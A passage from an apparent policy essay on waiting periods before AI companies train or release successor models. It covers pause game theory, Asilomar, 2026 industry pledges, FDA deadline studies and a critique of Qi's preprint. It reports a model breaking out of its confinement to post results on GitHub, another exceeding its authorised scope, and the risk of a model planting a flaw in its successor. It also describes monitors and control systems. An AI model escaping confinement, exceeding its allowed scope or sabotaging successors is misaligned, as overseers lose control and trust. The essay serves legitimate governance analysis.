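A visible wait also helps when the two developers decide at the same time. Suppose the wait is 60 days, each developer can check on the other after 14, and one that finds itself waiting alone starts work at once. It is then exposed for only 14 of the 60 days, so waiting alone is worth about 1.53 instead of 0, and jumping ahead is worth about 2.23 instead of 3. With those values, A should wait if it thinks B is at least 21% likely to wait.

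None of this works if each developer does better by proceeding whatever the other does. That happens if the reward for proceeding while the other waits rises from 3 to 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Proceeding then earns a developer 5 instead of 4 if the other waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the other proceeds, so B would proceed even after seeing A wait. Checking after 14 days doesn't help either, because both would still do better by proceeding for the remaining 46 days, so neither can credibly promise to keep waiting.

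Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to meet again. Suppose two developers each delay every new model until the other cheats, then never delay again. If cheating gains a developer 1 now and loses it 2 in every later round, waiting is at least as good as cheating when each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. But the threat of losing later cooperation doesn't deter a developer that expects its next model to win the race outright, because that developer expects no later round. The threat also works only if developers can detect each other's cheating.

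People close to the industry disagree about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hammond says the companies feel locked in one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi also quotes, says they are not in one, because the situation is so dangerous that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. Anthropic's report in June seemed closer to Hammond's view. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues could inherit the lead. Anthropic added that verification for earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

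So far, rivals can see very little. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run start. The best evidence outsiders have of a delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the delay is real. A rival deciding whether to match it would still need to know when it began and what work continued. thezvi, in *AI #189*, lists a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other, so at least one funder thinks this ability is needed and lacking.

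### Asilomar

In the 1970s, biologists jointly paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that the bacteria did not naturally carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the pause an approximate end.

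The letter came after a new technique made such experiments easy and worried the scientists who heard about it. No accident had prompted it. Berg had already held back alone in 1971, three years before scientists did so collectively. After another biologist objected, he postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. By then, the US National Institutes of Health had set up an advisory committee, a British working party had assessed the technique, and groups of specialists had drafted reports on the hazards of different experiments. About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed that some experiments should still not go ahead, but that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated hazard, such as using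 weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The advisory committee met the day after the conference closed, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976.

Berg, the chief organiser of the deferral, later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it. He was hardly a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible because an academic who secretly broke the agreement could not have published the result. An AI company, however, can profit from a forbidden experiment without telling anyone.

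The biologists had other advantages. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many depended on the same public funders. The letter ruled out only two narrow kinds of experiment, which left researchers plenty of other work. Commercial stakes were low, although Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the wait. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in 1976. By contrast, a share sale in November 2026 valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. A laboratory that cheated for seven months also could not have used its results to keep accelerating its later work. In terms of the game, the biologists stood to gain little by proceeding while others waited.

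Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a scheduled decision helps people who already prefer that everyone wait. But it does little to show that waiting averts disaster, because the hazards proved much smaller than the scientists had feared and the authorities later relaxed the rules.

### Statements and pledges in 2026

Anthropic announced its 14-day wait at the end of November 2026, so the joint steps taken earlier that year can't have been responses to it. They can still show what leads AI companies and governments to act together.

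On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them with their names withheld (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, report that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts supported the letter, and that Altman told an interviewer on the day of its publication that the pace might have to be managed. They also report that the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

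The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but its argument is based on the approach of fully automated AI research, not on any incident. It had so many signatures on the first day that its organisers had probably started before the disclosure. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down later, without committing anyone to do so. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Fist and Khan complain that "pacing" is vague, and suggest that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on a concrete threshold at which to slow down.

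In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei attributed his harder position to AI's growing part in building its successors and to the Hugging Face attack. He committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether the company was following its own safety practices. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. A public statement prompted his pledge, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one company conditioning its behaviour on another's.

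OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research has six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, though it had proposed a much broader survey. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack and can talk only to certain staff.

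OpenAI describes these arrangements as pilots designed to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Three safety researchers it had recently fired consider the conditions unacceptable. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic has not given evaluators the full access it promised either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

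None of the four assessments of OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI adopted a waiting period, these assessors could not tell Anthropic whether OpenAI was observing it. This gap is serious because embedded evaluators are the most practical way for rivals to check whether the others are waiting.

OpenAI attributes the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, according to the Associated Press. Amodei says the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Accord came 17 days after his essay, during OpenAI's 11-day training halt, and both the essay and the incident behind the halt may have contributed to it. Neither persuaded Trump to support slowing down. Alberto reports that he rejected Amodei's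 call, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though both governments had little sympathy for Amodei's argument. China's *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese president's state visit served as a deadline, since officials on both sides knew the date and had reason to have something ready to sign. This makes the agreement the year's best example of a fixed date helping rivals to coordinate. But neither government will learn through the channel when the other side's companies have finished a model or whether they are waiting to use it.

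### Pachocki's shared threshold

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers coordinate on a level of capability instead of a date. They would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting a standard that sets "a first limit on development" and states what would have to happen before anyone went further.

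His suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the *i*th token of a text of *N* tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

OpenAI measures the score on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, and a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

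Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in mathematics and hacking emerge at scores below 0.8. After an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical problems began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

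A shared limit is better than a shared wait at narrowing the gap between companies, because the leader reaches the limit first and stops while the followers keep working until they reach it too. That makes the limit less attractive to the leader, which may explain why Pachocki links it to a safety milestone that anyone could reach. A shared limit also differs from the if-then commitments that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024, when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published its own framework.

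The proposal is still far from an agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and that Microsoft's head of AI says companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't define the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

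A limit based on perplexity could also miss most progress, because perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score in OpenAI's own figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let through nearly all of it. The score has since started falling quickly again, so the measure may be more useful in future.

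No gate or single incident prompted the proposal. Pachocki cited Amodei's September essay in support, and had called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September. OpenAI had promised that month to work with other companies, with or without government support, on standards that include when development should slow or stop. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and presented shared limits as a way to carry out the White House Accord. The figures also put OpenAI at some disadvantage because they show competitors where it stands, which makes them better evidence of its intentions than another statement of support would be.

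### Whether one company should stop alone

All these efforts assume that companies should wait for one another. Some critics think a company that might be building something catastrophic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to argue against it. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, quotes his definition, under which companies worried about AI should stop even if the race continues without them, their employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

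In March, Alexander called it reasonable to ask every company to commit to pausing if all the others do, though he thought this very unlikely to happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something similar in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest without explicitly committing. Such conditional promises suit the first version of the game, in which each developer prefers to wait if the other does. They also require nothing of anyone while one company refuses, and Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's conditional pledge in June as one that would never have to be kept.

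Alexander opposes stopping alone because he thinks a global pause will probably fail, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, companies that take the danger seriously are still at the frontier. If those companies stop and their most worried employees quit, he argues, less careful people will build the most powerful models. He estimates the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25%, and thinks a really good version of the fallback plan would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

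Mowshowitz agrees that many good outcomes depend on the fallback plan and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a company needs an extremely good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the defence that somebody else would build it anyway. He expects resignations and moderate forms of stopping to help bring about a pause, and thinks they might also improve the fallback plan. He considers the practical difference between the two sides smaller than it looks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also published a reply to Alexander, on 28 November.

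Häggström agrees with Mowshowitz and Buterin and is the most categorical. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do.

Häggström and Alexander disagree partly about a matter of fact. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% while two companies race. If one stops and the risk falls to 20% because the race slows and the public takes notice, Häggström is right. If the risk rises to 30% because the more careful company has left, Alexander is right. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and the answer could differ from one company to another.

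Amodei's position is between theirs. He has delayed one training run by six weeks without asking anything of his rivals, but he opposes a pause. The delay is a real concession if American companies are only a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead, though Profile.ru reports that smaller-scale work continues and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei places Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind at best, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

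Amodei also believes that restraint spreads, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. The effect is stronger, he says, when Anthropic leads, which gives him a reason not to fall too far behind. Altman's pledge on evaluators supports this view, since OpenAI copied the promise within a day, though the terms it signed two months later suggest that practices are harder to copy than promises.

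Alexander has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, and thezvi repeats the question. If Amodei would welcome such a pause, the obstacle is Anthropic's lack of assurance about its rivals, which visible gates could help provide. Visibility would not persuade him to accept a pause if he would still prefer to continue.

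## How pressure to approve quickly wears a gate down

Even a developer that would gladly wait if its rivals did gains by waiting a little less than they do. Its customers want the next model, and its government may want domestic companies to stay ahead. Under this pressure, a gate can remain in force for years while the delay it causes shrinks to very little.

### Six routes to a shorter delay

The most obvious way to weaken a gate is to shorten its waiting period. Every developer under the rule gains from this, so they can lobby for it together, and officials gain too if people judge them by their speed. American drug review moved in this direction. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA substantial fees, and in return the agency works to deadlines. In 1997 Congress cut the standard review time to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's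 *Prescription for Error?* (2008). By 2008 the fees covered about half of the agency's $680 million annual spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A drug deadline sets a maximum time, unlike an AI waiting period, which sets a minimum. But in both cases the companies that lose from delay are well organised, while most of the people who benefit from it never know that they do.

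A developer can also shorten the wait without changing the official period by starting it early. If the wait begins when training ends, the developer can declare a checkpoint finished and keep training it while the days pass. Doing this ten days before training actually ends cuts a 14-day wait to four days and a 60-day wait to 50, so short waits lose a much larger share of their length. Only the developer benefits, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

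A developer can also avoid a gate by calling a new model a minor update. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so somebody has to decide which models do. Suppose a law applies to any model at least 10% better than its predecessor on some agreed measure, and a developer produces a series of models, each 4% better than the one before. None of them has to wait, although the fifth is 22% better than the model the series started from. If the law compared each model with the last one that had waited, the third would have to wait.

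Developers that improve their models in small steps gain a lot from a loose definition. Companies slightly behind the leader may gain even more, since they can finish one generation after another without advancing the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that large developers with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

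Wider exemptions help any research team that can describe its work as safety. Some of those teams will be right, and they gain time that they ought to have. The cost is easy to calculate with the earlier formula for the effective delay. If a share *x* of capability research goes ahead with the new model under an exemption, the formula becomes:

effective delay = *d*(1 − *x*)(1 − *s*_old / *s*_new)

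If research runs at a speed of 1.5 before approval and 2 after it, a 14-day wait delays research by 3.5 days when no work bypasses the gate, and by 2.1 days when 40% of the work does.

Approval by default rewards a developer for answering questions slowly, because the deadline arrives even if reviewers are still waiting for answers. It is also comfortable for reviewers, who never have to sign an approval. Kelsey kept thalidomide out only by finding a new gap in the application each time the deadline approached. The wait in Amodei's proposal would also end unless an agency acted to extend it.

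OpenAI has made refusal the default in its own research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that the company announced in November. Each time a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is down, every request fails. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Control Room decides whether a job may produce its next piece of output, which is a much smaller decision than whether a model may build its successor. But it shows that a large developer can run its daily research under a rule that stops jobs unless they receive approval.

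The last route is a waiver for developers whose rivals have moved ahead. Once one company uses the waiver to catch up, another can cite that company as a rival, so a single exception can release everyone. A company outside the rule can also set this off. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Under a generous waiver, any one of them might have excused Anthropic from waiting.

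Each of these changes can look reasonable. Suppose a law sets a 90-day wait and lobbying reduces it to 60. Developers start the clock 15 days early, which leaves 45. Exemptions let 30% of the research continue during the wait, making it equivalent to about 32 days, and half of all new models avoid it by passing as minor updates. The average wait is then about 16 days per model, less than a fifth of what the legislators intended, although the law is still in force.

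### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best measurements of how time pressure affects a gate come from medicine. In the best-known study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the approval times of every new molecular entity (a drug that regulators have never approved before in any form) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After review deadlines took effect, more approvals fell just before a deadline. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. A problem counted as severe if the drug had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, or left the market.

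The FDA immediately disputed the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not replicate them. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, and the differences between the two sets of data were not small. Janet Woodcock, who headed drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

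Carpenter replied that summer with a letter to the journal, a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, and said that the FDA had missed many too. In the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near a deadline was now three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times, but Carpenter considered his conclusion intact.

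The corrected result is still fragile. Calculated from those percentages alone, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 18. It depends on about 13 drugs with severe problems in the deadline group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 were counted there by mistake, the range would include zero. The two sides were arguing about errors of about that size. They also seem to have disagreed about which approvals were close to a deadline, since Carpenter put only 28% of his drugs in that group, while Throckmorton said the vast majority of approvals belonged in it.

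The study is good evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide, because the pile-up appeared only after the deadlines did, but it is weaker evidence that rushing makes decisions worse. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline nears, and it may also be more dangerous. Approvals of such drugs would cluster near the deadline and lead to more harm later even if nobody had rushed.

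### Surges before holidays

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying dates with no official significance for drug review, such as the end of the year, the end of the month and the week before a national holiday. If approvals cluster before Christmas, the most likely reason is that people want to finish pending work before the holiday.

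Drug approvals cluster at the end of the year and before holidays. Between 1980 and 2016, the FDA gave 15% of its approvals in December, about twice the average for the other months. In the international sample, which covers Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, December's share was 21%. Only American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and only Asian approvals rose before the Lunar New Year. Characteristics of the drugs can't easily explain these local differences.

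Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. If officials were working towards a formal yearly quota, American approvals should have surged in September, when the FDA's financial year ends. If companies were timing their applications to reach a tired reviewer in December, ordinary applications should have surged in February and priority applications in June, but neither did. December's drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked than those approved in other months. In years with few approvals before December, the December surge was larger and its drugs had even more reported side effects.

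Drugs approved in December had about twice as many reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. The FDA told the *Wall Street Journal* that the American surge was largely in the past. Becker's also reports that almost 40% of the agency's approvals came in December in the years before the 1992 law, compared with about 12% of approvals of entirely new drugs now. An even spread would be a little over 8%, so a modest surge remains.

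This design separates the effect of haste from the effect of the drug better than Carpenter's does, because the calendar has nothing to do with whether a medicine is safe. But it can't show that the hurried approvals did more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they have no data on the patients the same drugs helped, and if regulators are usually too cautious, some haste could do good. Popular drugs also get more side-effect reports simply because more people take them.

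One possible reason tired reviewers approve drugs instead of rejecting them is that everyone can count approvals at once, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. This imbalance would be worse for AI succession. A new model is on sale within months, but if it had planted a flaw in its successor, people might never trace the flaw back to its approval.

Rushed approval does less damage, however, when the benefit comes from the delay itself. If a minimum wait of 60 days is enforced, a careless approval on day 60 wastes whatever people learned during the wait, but the delay has still happened. The drug studies are therefore a warning mainly about the power to refuse approval or extend the wait, because officials with a backlog, a fixed deadline and little understanding of the model will tend to approve it.

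### Qi's argument that waits backfire

Qi (2026) claims that any mandatory delay makes companies submit their models earlier and in worse condition. The paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, is a preprint marked preliminary and has not yet been peer-reviewed. If the claim were right, a gate would be worse than having no gate, even before anyone weakened it.

In Qi's model, two companies each develop one AI system. Its quality *q*(*t*) rises with development time *t*, quickly at first and then more slowly. Customers value the system at *v*(*q*), and it does harm *h*(*q*) to society, which falls as quality rises. Whoever releases first gets more than half of the market. Money that arrives later is worth less, at a discount rate *r*, so a company that releases at time *t* earns:

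profit = *e*^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × market share

Each company wants to release just before the other, so the release date moves earlier until a company would do as well to release second with a better product. Qi calls this date *t*\*. One unit of time is how long it takes to close 63% of the gap between a system's current quality and the best possible. In the worked example, where the first company gets 70% of the market, *t*\* is 0.38. A company with no rival would wait until 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64.

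Now the government requires a wait of Δ between submission and release. Qi assumes that development stops on submission, as it does when a drug company sends the FDA a finished formula. A company that submits at time *a* earns:

profit = *e*^(−*r*(*a* + Δ)) × *v*(*q*(*a*)) × market share

Qi concludes that both companies submit at *t*\* − Δ so that they can still release at *t*\*. The public gets the product on the same day as before, but the companies have put less work into it. With a delay of 0.19, quality falls from 32% of the maximum to 17%, and Qi's measure of social welfare falls from −0.587 to −1.144.

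This conclusion does not follow from the equations. The delay multiplies a company's profit by *e*^(−*r*Δ) whether it goes first or second, so the factor cancels out when the company compares the two, and the delay gives it no new reason to hurry. Qi's appendix divides by this factor and reaches the same condition as without a delay, but then gives the answer as *t*\* − Δ when it should be *t*\*. The companies submit on the same date and at the same quality as they would without the delay, and release Δ later. With Qi's numbers, welfare comes to about −0.576, slightly better than with no rule, because the harm arrives a little later.

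Companies could still have a reason to hurry if the wait did not apply to everyone. If a foreign rival will launch on a known date, a company that must wait 60 days has to submit 60 days before that date to match it. The same is true if customers all buy at a fixed time of year. So although Qi's general result fails, the danger Qi identified is real for rules that cover only some competitors.

Qi's assumptions also fit succession badly. The most important is that development stops at submission, whereas under Anthropic's rule, safety work on the new model continues throughout the wait. Qi says that the result depends on this assumption and that a delay would improve quality if companies could keep working. A law could accidentally make the assumption true if it treated every safety fix as a new model and restarted the wait, because developers would then have a reason to leave faults unfixed.

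Qi also assumes in the main model that nobody learns anything during the wait. But a period of limited use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed behaviour that the tests had missed. Qi accepts that such information could outweigh the drawbacks of freezing a model. In a later part of the preprint, on staged releases, companies learn about risks from a small launch before a large one.

The model assumes that better AI systems are always safer and that a perfect one does no harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but people who worry about recursive self-improvement fear a system that works extremely well. If developers submitted earlier, weaker systems, those systems would be less able to build successors, which would serve the gate's purpose. The danger would be that developers saved time by cutting safety training while keeping the capability. The model can't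 represent that choice because it uses a single number for quality.

Finally, Qi's result holds only if the rewards of going first begin at submission. In succession, the reward is a faster start on the next generation, which the developer gets only after the wait ends.

Qi recommends minimum quality standards instead of delays, though standards require expertise that a simple delay does not. Qi acknowledges that the European Union has struggled to define its technical standards, and that a vague standard may become a delay in practice. Qi's argument could be tested in China, where companies have had to file their generative AI services and pass a security assessment before launch since August 2023. If Qi is right, models submitted under that system should be measurably worse than similar models launched elsewhere.

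### Pledges that companies loosened or withdrew

The AI industry's record up to early 2026 mostly supports the view that competition wears safeguards down. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks. Qi quotes industry sources as saying that companies were releasing models "without a lot of holding time", and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. In December, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI and moved staff from other products to speed up its response. This evidence is second-hand and partly anonymous, but if it is accurate, companies shortened their review periods without announcing it.

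OpenAI had also narrowed the scope of its safety framework. The first version, from 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, according to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also allowed the release of models with "High" capability if their safeguards reduced the risk enough. The old scores already took safeguards into account, so this second change is smaller than it looks.

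The 2025 version put the ability to act alone for long periods into a "research" category, for dangers that did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. A year later, a model that OpenAI had built for very long tasks broke out of its confinement to post its results on GitHub. OpenAI's published criteria were reasonable, and included that a risk be plausible, measurable and severe. But requiring a risk to be measurable exempts the risks that nobody can yet measure, which are the ones a gate with poorly informed reviewers is supposed to help with most.

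Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more direct. The company dropped its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This works as a standing waiver, because the leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic would seldom have a large enough lead for the promise to apply.

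In June, Anthropic made the same argument more fully, according to Quartz. It said a pause by one company would change who was ahead without giving society a real chance to deliberate. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November even though none of this was in place.

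### The pauses of 2026

Since July, companies have stopped work more often than their written promises required. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff assessed research jobs individually before letting them resume, and that in mid-August a significant number were still waiting for more secure computers.

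OpenAI also told its staff that when a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, so uncertainty leads to a stop, as with Control Room. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said the new standards as a whole caused significant costs and delays.

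Not every rival joined the pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration in the same month. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since pointed out that it stopped despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. That description is fair, but it could also become a reason for OpenAI to do less next time.

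The table shows what had happened to each measure by the end of November. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the large August run.

| Measure | Status | Grounds for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Ended in August after two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ended on 28 August | Smaller runs to check behaviour, safeguards and alignment |
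| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October after 11 days | Training moved offline |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back as of 18 November | Model must meet OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic's pre-training of its next model | Delayed until January at the earliest | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Paused as of 30 November | Better detection of misuse |

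OpenAI ended all three of its completed pauses on its own judgement. It made specific changes first, which is better than waiting for attention to move on, but the first set was not enough. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the September breakout, through a network fault, came 23 days later. An outside approver might have insisted on a more thorough check of the network before the restart. The new monitoring did work, however. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that an AI monitor watching the training caught the September escape, so OpenAI could stop within days, whereas it had taken weeks or months to notice some earlier incidents.

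GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account of its risk management, OpenAI still listed the model among those it was holding back and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. Because the decision concerned public release, it is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to lose sales than of its willingness to slow succession.

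Anthropic's delay is a harder test of commercial pressure, because it overlapped with the company's stock-market listing on 19 November. The company was worth $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading and later about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, which quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". The shares fell below their issue price of $83 in the week before his essay. The Straits Times reported that they were up about 8%, at $98.85, on the morning it appeared. Shareholders did not obviously punish the company for announcing a wait, though one morning's trading proves little and investors already knew of a training delay from the prospectus.

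Anthropic also used the time to move technical staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count doesn't measure how serious they were. Fixes like these are the simplest benefit that supporters of a gate expect from delay, because they require only engineers with time to do the work, without a reviewer or a new discovery about the model.

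The release pause has been less of a burden so far. Anthropic's last release came ten days before the listing, so by the end of the month the pause had lasted three weeks at most, less than half the gap before that release. Freedom Bunker reports that releases will stay on hold until the company is better at flagging misuse. The burden will grow if that takes until spring.

The record suggests that competition weakened safeguards while nothing had visibly gone wrong, and that the events of July reversed this for a time. OpenAI's stops all followed incidents or warning signs. Anthropic says its delay did not, but the company decided on it in the months after the Hugging Face attack, which had hardened Amodei's position. If fear of another such attack sustains these measures, they will weaken as the memory fades, and a gate would be most at risk during a long period without incidents.

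The stops have also been short. The two completed stops whose duration is known lasted 14 and 11 days. Anthropic's training delay will reach 42 days if it holds until January, and no leading developer has yet completed a voluntary stop of 60 days, the low end of Amodei's range. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its progress on safety justifies starting the next run. It wrote the test and will judge the result itself, while answering to shareholders and competing with four new Gemini models.

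## Rules that keep a waiting period from shrinking

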